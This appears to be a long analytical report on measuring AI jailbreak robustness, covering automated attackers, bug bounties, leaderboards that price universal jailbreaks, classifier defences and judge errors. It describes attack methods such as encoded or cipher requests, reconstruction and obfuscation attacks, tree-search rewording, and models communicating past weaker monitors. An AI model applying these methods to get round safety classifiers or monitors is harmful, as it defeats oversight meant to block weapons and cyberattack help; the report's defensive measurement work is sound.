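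OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered an attack called the "fake chain of thought", which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the improvement did not come from simply refusing more requests.

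If every attempt had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker would need 2,000 attempts on average. But the figure is an average over many test environments, and some may be far easier to attack than others. It also measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. A low rate could mean that few working attacks remain, or that GPT-5.6 has learned to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. Training a new attacker from scratch against GPT-5.6 would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI says it kept finding new threats that could break existing models as it scaled up the self-play training, so working attacks remained after at least the earlier rounds.

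### Whether fixes stop attacks nobody has found

A simple example shows why it matters how many attacks each fix stops. Suppose 10,000 kinds of attack work on a model, and anyone who searches is equally likely to find each of them. Testers find attacks one by one, and the developer fixes each. With narrow patching, a fix stops only the attack that prompted it. With broad transfer, each fix stops 5% of all the attacks that still work. In a third case, 9,000 of the attacks come from familiar families and the other 1,000 from a family that the testers do not know about. Each fix then stops 5% of the familiar attacks that still work and none of the unfamiliar ones.

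| Fixes made | Working attacks left: narrow patching | Broad transfer | Transfer within known families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 5,987 | 6,389 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 59 | 1,053 |
| 200 | 9,800 | fewer than 1 | 1,000 |

After 100 fixes, someone who searches at random needs 1% more effort than before under narrow patching, but about 170 times as much under broad transfer. In the third case, the effort rises about tenfold and then levels off. Testers who keep to the familiar families would almost never succeed in that case, while an attacker who starts with the unknown family would notice no change. Testers could not tell the three cases apart by rerunning the original 100 attacks, because all 100 would fail in each case.

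The classifier experiments by Howe and colleagues look most like the third case. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. When the researchers moved the GCG string from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The attack still used the same search method and number of tokens, so the change of position alone was enough to make the protection unreliable.

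One study found that quick repairs to a defence also worked well against similar new attacks. Because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each type quickly. Their method took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, and trained a safeguard classifier on the results. This cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on attacks that the paper calls "out-of-distribution".

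Those out-of-distribution attacks were variants of the same six strategies. For example, the classifier was given requests in a Caesar cipher or as numerical character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. Another variant put more examples in a many-shot prompt. The experiment did not hold out a whole strategy for testing, so it shows that one example can help block close variants of an attack, but not that it helps against a new kind. The method also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack. OpenAI later adopted a similar routine for its browser agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for exploits so that the company can patch them before anyone uses them in the wild.

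Better evidence for broad transfer comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on three types of harmful input together, and about as many when trained on only one: 97.2% with GCG attacks, 98.3% with jailbreaks written by people, and 96.4% with plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. This suggests that the defence learned to recognise harmful requests rather than particular ways of disguising them. Every version also wrongly refused 10% to 11% of requests in a test of over-refusal.

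Other researchers found weaker transfer. *Steering Beyond the Support* says some defences fail on new attacks because they rely on a fixed, limited set of known jailbreaks. Extra safety training can even make another attack more effective, as it did for the gradient-based attack on the SafeRL model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. The simple model above does not allow for fixes that help other attacks.

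Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, offer a possible reason for the mixed results. They propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones, such as inventing a role or hiding a word. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* compresses about 17,000 skills from 32 papers on attacks into a dictionary of about 400 basic ones. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could in principle train a model to resist every basic skill, but not every combination, because 400 skills can form 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million sets of three. For protection to be broad, a model that has learned to resist the skills separately would also have to resist them in combination.

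In all these transfer tests, the "unseen" attacks were new to the defence, but the researchers already knew them. Results on held-out families are therefore weak evidence about families that no one has invented. A developer can get better evidence by giving the repaired model to new testers who have not seen the earlier attacks, then sorting their successful attacks by type. If nearly all of these belong to new types, the earlier fixes were narrow. If the testers find almost nothing, broad transfer becomes more likely, but only for the kinds of attack those testers know how to search for.

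## Automated tests that price a jailbreak

Several organisations now run the same attacks against many models to compare how much effort each model takes to break. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak on each of four leading models. A jailbreak counts as universal here if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

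### Building and screening the attacks

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 put the harmful request inside other text, such as a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. 17 change its form, for example by encoding it, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The team rewrote most of the published prompts because developers tend to patch exact copies of widely circulated prompts.

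A variant combines one request-carrying technique with a selection of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. More than 10^8 variants are possible. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both sets cover the 23 request-carrying techniques about evenly. The red-teamer picked the other parts from experience, without tailoring them to any model or domain.

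The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain. Half ask for technical details that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half state a harmful aim plainly. Sending every variant with every request to four models would take 2.16 million prompts, so the team filters the variants in three stages. It first tries each variant on eight requests per domain and keeps it for that domain only if at least four succeed. It then tries the remaining variants on 24 new requests, of which at least 12 must succeed. Finally, it tries the variants that pass on all 72 requests, and a variant counts as universal if at least 54 succeed.

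The first stage uses 240,000 prompts and removes most weak variants. A variant that works on 10% of requests has a 0.5% chance of passing, while one that works on 80% has a 99% chance. Three automated judges score how fully each answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attack succeeds only if all three scores are high enough.

### What the searches found

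The team tested the four models in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search, from half as many variants. Per variant, that is about 12 times as many on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. Most exploited the same weak points that random search found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mainly left out techniques that do little or make an attack worse. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made the attacks more effective but did not uncover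 a different kind of weakness.

In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical results do not support this, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, and the jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one domain.

Random search found none for biology on Gemini either, although it found some in each of the other four domains. Filters may explain the difference. When the team sent requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model could answer, but at most 3% of those in any other domain. Other defences can work too, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every variant even though OpenAI's service blocked at most 3% of the chemical requests sent without a jailbreak.

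### From a search to a price

The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten versions of the same trick count as ten jailbreaks in the average.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who works on one domain, tries variants in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The rest get 103 attempts in total, the smallest number that can reliably distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The expected cost is

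cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (V / W) × R.

- c is the average price of an attempt, which depends on the length of the text and the provider's charges.
- s is the average chance that a variant passes the eight-request test. The bracket therefore gives the average number of attempts per variant, which is 17.5 if s is 10%.
- V is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests. If W is 20 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker expects to try 50 variants. For the longer test, the formula treats variants that work on half of requests or fewer as useless and those that work on at least 90% as fully reliable.
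- R corrects for working variants that resemble each other, based on the share of techniques they have in common. With ten equally good variants, R is 1 if they share nothing distinctive and 10 if they are all built from the same parts.

If c is 5 cents and R is 2, these example values give a cost of $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50.

The correction R probably makes the estimate too high. If ten of 1,000 variants work, an attacker who tries them in random order needs about 91 tries to find one, whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix.

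The table compares the average with the estimates for attackers who stop at the first find. The ranges cover the four domains other than biology.

| Model | Average cost per find | Eight-request test first | 103 attempts on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by every method, though the order of the domains varies by method. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, at $24 per find, but the most expensive of the four for an attacker who stops at the first find, at $206. This could happen if many of the cyberattack finds were near-copies, which lower the average but count for less in the formula.

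All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a newcomer would spend.

### The price when nothing is found

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no variant was universal, so W is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues instead set W to 3, the largest value the rule of three allows at 95% confidence. They conclude that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

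This is a limit on the average cost, so some attackers would pay less. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending $14,200.

The figure also seems to leave out the savings from the eight-request test. It is the same whether an attacker uses that test or makes 103 attempts on every variant, and it hardly changes when the test's length varies from 1 to 30 requests. But if almost no variant passes the test, the formula requires only about 8 attempts per variant instead of 103, which would lower the limit to about $1,100.

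FAR.AI's claim that prices differ more than a hundredfold comes from comparing the $14,200 limit with Grok's $58 average. When both figures assume 103 attempts on every variant, breaking the models that withstood the attacks costs at least 15 times as much as breaking Grok, or at least five times as much when both assume the short test. The true differences could be far larger.

### What the failed search leaves open

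Random search had no successes in 1,000 draws on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, their success rates could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean some 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 10^8 variants. Random search succeeded with 1.8% of variants on Gemini and 6.3% on Grok. On its own, the lack of successes therefore suggests only that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have less than about a sixth as many working variants as Gemini and a twentieth as many as Grok.

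The 500 expert variants are stronger evidence of a difference between the models. None worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while 46% worked on Gemini and 77% on Grok. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.6%, but only for the kinds of variant this red-teamer would choose.

Even 300,000 is not a firm maximum, because the program did not sample the variants evenly. It drew about 43 for each request-carrying technique, although some techniques may allow far more combinations than others. A technique could still have a success rate of about 7% even if all 43 of its sampled variants failed. If that technique accounted for half of the 10^8 variants, more than 3 million of its variants could be universal jailbreaks.

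The 75% threshold also excludes attacks that could help someone with a single goal. A variant that works on a third of requests would almost never pass the last stage, but an attacker who wants one particular answer could try several such variants.

The 10^8 variants are a tiny part of the attack surface. The test did not cover agents that use tools, or conversations that change in response to the model's replies. It also excluded all adaptive attacks, because running a new search for each target would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, on which static attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave likewise says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

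According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the problem had been addressed, and FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13. FAR.AI's finding of no universal cyber jailbreaks therefore applies to the safeguards after that fix.

### Adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models

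*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the study of 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's models, compared static and adaptive attacks. The static attacks included fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates. In another attack, a language model reworded the request once to make it more persuasive. A tree search tried several wordings, kept the four most promising, wrote three variations of each, and repeated this to a depth of three.

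| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed disguises produced 17 of the 620 confirmed successes on Fable 5, so a test using only these disguises would have missed almost all of the weaknesses. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result because the Italian study counted individual answers on many subjects, including misinformation and harassment, while FAR.AI looked for reusable attacks in a few dangerous domains. In cybersecurity, the tree search succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Fable 5 and persuasion on none.

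Part of the tree search's advantage comes from making more attempts, since it can send about 30 prompts per request while each fixed disguise uses one. If attempts were independent, 30 tries at the fixed disguises' rates would succeed on about 5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 1% of requests to Fable 5. Feedback also matters less than the comparison suggests, because about half of the tree search's successes on both Fable models came at its first step, before it had refined anything.

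Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the prompts from the tree search and the persuasion attack, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered prompts, the tree search succeeded about equally often on the two models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. According to the study, Fable 5's apparent advantage against the tree search comes largely from declining to answer. These non-answers still increase attacker effort, because the attacker has to send the unanswered prompts too.

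The worse results for Fable 5.1 may partly reflect a better attacker. The researchers added Fable 5.1 in a later round and used a newer language model to write the attacks. They have not retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, so they trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

### Newer leaderboards

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. On Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. If every attempt had the same chance, a chemical violation would take an average of about 71 attempts on the OpenAI model and 18 on the Google one.

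The chance of success also varies greatly between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular attacker would need to spend.

Other leaderboards do not measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Only one of its five evaluations was designed to test whether models still refuse when attacked with common techniques.

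Rankings can also change quickly. In August, the security company F5 reported in *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) that Fable 5 had entered its leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, the same models at the extremes as in FAR.AI's results. A later version of the leaderboard, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, places the newer Grok 4.7 High third. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

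FAR.AI's prices cover only models that companies run on their own servers, but an attacker can also choose a model with downloadable weights. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak for its predecessor worked on it unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful requests. The high price of breaking Fable 5 offers little protection against an attacker who is satisfied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers.

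### Judges that miss successes

FAR.AI's team checked its automated judges by labelling 600 answers by hand. The judges counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These errors could easily hide a real universal jailbreak, but they are unlikely to create a false one, because the judges would have to mistake many of the 72 answers for successes.

If the judges miss 23.6% of successes at random, a variant has to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. One that works on 90% would score about 69% and not count. In biology, where the judges missed 33% of successes, even a variant that always worked would score only 67% on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because ten expert variants did reach the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3. This suggests that the judges miss fewer of the detailed answers that strong jailbreaks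 produce.

The miss rate in the full test could also be higher than 23.6%, because the team chose the answers partly by the judges' verdicts. For Grok and Gemini, it chose about equal numbers of apparent successes and failures. People counted 58 of the 206 apparent failures, or 28%, as successes. In a real run, apparent failures can far outnumber apparent successes. If the judges marked 10% of all answers as successes and missed successes made up 28% of the rest, the miss rate would be about 72%.

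The judges' miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the team checked 100 answers each from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks that the judges could have missed. Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors do not affect the comparison between models, but this sample cannot confirm that for these two.

The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends on how many judges must agree that it worked. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used five judges from different companies and counted a success only if at least four agreed. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the answers it reviewed, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. On Opus 4.8, the combined success rate of the tree search and persuasion would have been 10.4% if one judge were enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the most robust model under every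 agreement rule, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 under the two most lenient rules and better under the others. The panel reviewed only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones.

### Success rates that cannot be compared

The choice of judge can change which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack, which translated each request into languages that are rare in training data, ranked first with a 96% success rate under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back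 into English.

The number of attempts can also change how attacks rank. On the same model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a science-fiction template. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack five answers per request, which gave the template more attempts than before and the rewriting attack fewer. Under that limit, the template's success rate was 50 points higher than the rewriting attack's.

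More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 2.3% of failed answers and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of passing at least one of 100 failed answers to the same request. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request 100 times to Llama 2. The success rate was 100% when measured by the search for refusal phrases but 50% when measured by the language-model judge. The industry group MLCommons warns that judge error rates in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark are still too high for high-stakes decisions.

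### Whether the answers are useful

An attacker can break a model and still get a wrong answer. Research on the "jailbreak tax" measures how much capability a model loses when a jailbreak makes it comply. FAR.AI required detailed and relevant answers but did not check whether they were correct, and its labellers were red-teamers rather than experts in the weapons concerned. If a procedure has ten steps and each is correct 90% of the time, all ten are correct only about 35% of the time. An attacker who cannot spot the errors would have to pay for failed experiments as well as for the jailbreak.

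This loss may have protected against misuse of weaker models, but it seems to disappear as models become more capable, according to Timm and colleagues' reading of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen hide both the request and the answer in a cipher, which gives the model extra work that could reduce its accuracy. If the loss does disappear, a universal jailbreak that costs $58 to find would be worth more to an attacker on each new model.

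The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November 2026 to grade jailbreaks by severity, much as security teams already grade software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grade would depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's price measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, and its 75% threshold measures how widely the jailbreak works within a domain, but neither measures how much the answers would help an attacker.

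## Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests only static attacks, but a human attacker can learn from each refusal. Developers and governments have therefore asked red-teamers to attack well-defended models and recorded how many hours the red-teamers spent. In most of these campaigns, red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, because someone who wants to make a weapon needs answers to many questions.

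### Anthropic's first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes harmful and harmless exchanges that cover the list. Programs translate and reword these exchanges or disguise them with known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

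Anthropic tested prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). It invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told them how the system worked, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered. An automated grader passed answers that scored at least half as many points for detail as an average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could see which of their answers had passed and try once more.

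None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the best reports exploited the grader more than the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points for their length.

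Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of limited use to an attacker who needs help with a long process. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, since it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard.

One reported jailbreak appeared to be universal, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifiers had worked, although it would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

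Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into fixed blocks, counted the blocks in which each participant used the system, and calibrated the totals against participants' own reports. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is close to the lower end of that interval. They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimates too high.

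The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. A filter that blocked every request would be impossible to jailbreak, so a measure of attacker effort means little without the refusal rate.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then revised the system, mainly by greatly expanding the constitution's descriptions of harmless content and resetting the thresholds. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level.

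Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which required putting parts of the answer to the last question in the prompt and making substantial changes for some of the other questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

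| | First bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Revised system with few extra refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automated grader available throughout |
| Participants counted | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one level |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
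| Largest single reward offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The 3,700 hours cover only people who passed at least one level. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours. The smaller total is a better guide to people with some skill at jailbreaking, but leaving out those who passed no level overstates the number of successes per hour.

The results are too sparse to show that the revised system was weaker than the prototype. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one success per 1,000 hours, and 4,720 hours with a rate as high as one per 1,600. At one success per 1,000 hours, ten people working full time would have a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within two and a half weeks. The challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours is well below both limits. If the prototype had the same rate, there was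 a 28% chance that 4,720 hours of attacks would find nothing.

The rules also made the challenge easier than a real attack. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which takes much longer than asking a grader. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

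### Cheaper classifiers and fewer finds

Further testing revealed two ways around the paired classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through something harmless, such as a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in code or metaphor, so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that sees nothing else. The jailbreak tax for these disguises can be large. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks.

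In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a first classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the production system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The whole system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

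Red-teamers attacked all four versions for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They had eight target questions, and an answer again passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Finds per thousand queries | Relative running cost |
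|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

Four of the attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system produced no universal jailbreak. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

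Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four, but one find is too few to establish that. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, and a difference at least that favourable to them would occur by chance only about one time in 22.

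The rules also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the questions and gave participants the old ones with their marking schemes, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. This may have discouraged people from working on or reporting partial successes, some of which would have counted as high-risk.

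Testers spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 580 hours, at 95% confidence. This is a weaker guarantee than the first bounty gave for the prototype, though the production system may well be harder to break.

### The UK institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own experts attack leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that these experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The report also compares how long they needed to get answers about biological misuse from two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. The older system took 10 minutes and the newer one over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

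Ten minutes were enough for the older system because a publicly known attack worked on it. The experts had to invent a new attack for the newer system, so the 40-fold increase is the ratio of the time to develop a new attack to the time to apply an existing one. If someone published the new attack, the next attacker might need only minutes to break the newer system, unless its developer had fixed the weakness.

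The time taken by a single search is also only a rough estimate of the average. If the chance of success per hour is constant, about one search in ten ends within a tenth of the average time, and about one in twenty takes at least three times the average. With one search per system, a measured ratio of 40 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600. The fact that a new attack was needed is better evidence of progress than the exact ratio.

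Seven hours is also far less than the thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties, but AISI's figure is the time one expert needed to succeed, while Anthropic's totals include the work of many people, most of whom failed.

### Capability and investment

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand their situation well enough to refuse harmful requests reliably. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) argues that this has not been the main source of progress. His evidence comes from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. Capability, as measured by GPQA score, was positively correlated with robustness but explained less than 10% of the variation across models (R² = 0.097).

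Davies attributes the large gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. This 30-fold difference supports his explanation, because the model's general capability was the same in both cases and cannot account for it. The team also needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others.

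Investment may explain only part of the difference between domains. AISI suggests that some kinds of misuse are easier to block because fewer legitimate requests resemble them, so a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. The same investment might therefore achieve less against hacking, since security professionals have to make many of the same requests as attackers.

The low R² also doesn't show that capability has no effect. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were harder for a given attacker to break, and differences between companies' safeguards could hide such an effect in the competition. Capability can also help the attacker. AISI points out that a capable model may understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not, so the attacker and the model can communicate undetected.

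### Times for 2026 models

Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). This is close to the seven hours for the newer system in AISI's comparison, which concerned biology. The attackers may also have improved, so the similar times don't show that defences stopped improving. Davies said in 2025 that his team responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks.

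Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, defines robustness by the effort, expertise and number of attempts an attacker needs. Anthropic expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts." AISI's red-teamers developed a jailbreak within a few hours of access, but their reported result was for single questions. This result is harder to compare with Anthropic's forecast because most of the testing used longer tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or taking over a target system.

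The time to first success also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its release and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. By Anthropic's standard, the safeguards had not yet failed, so the time to first success would be longer than the hacker's claim implies.

OpenAI reported a refusal rate for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, instead of a time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier level. This shows progress on OpenAI's tests, but it can't be converted into expert hours, because an expert who finds one reliable technique among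 the remaining 8.5% can keep using it.

### Pooled hours and individual searches

Davies himself calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". A total number of hours doesn't account for differences in skill or show how the work was divided. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and the 339 people counted in the public challenge averaged 11. Suppose a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours because each step builds on the last. If 183 people each stopped after 26 hours, they would all fail despite working more than 4,700 hours in total.

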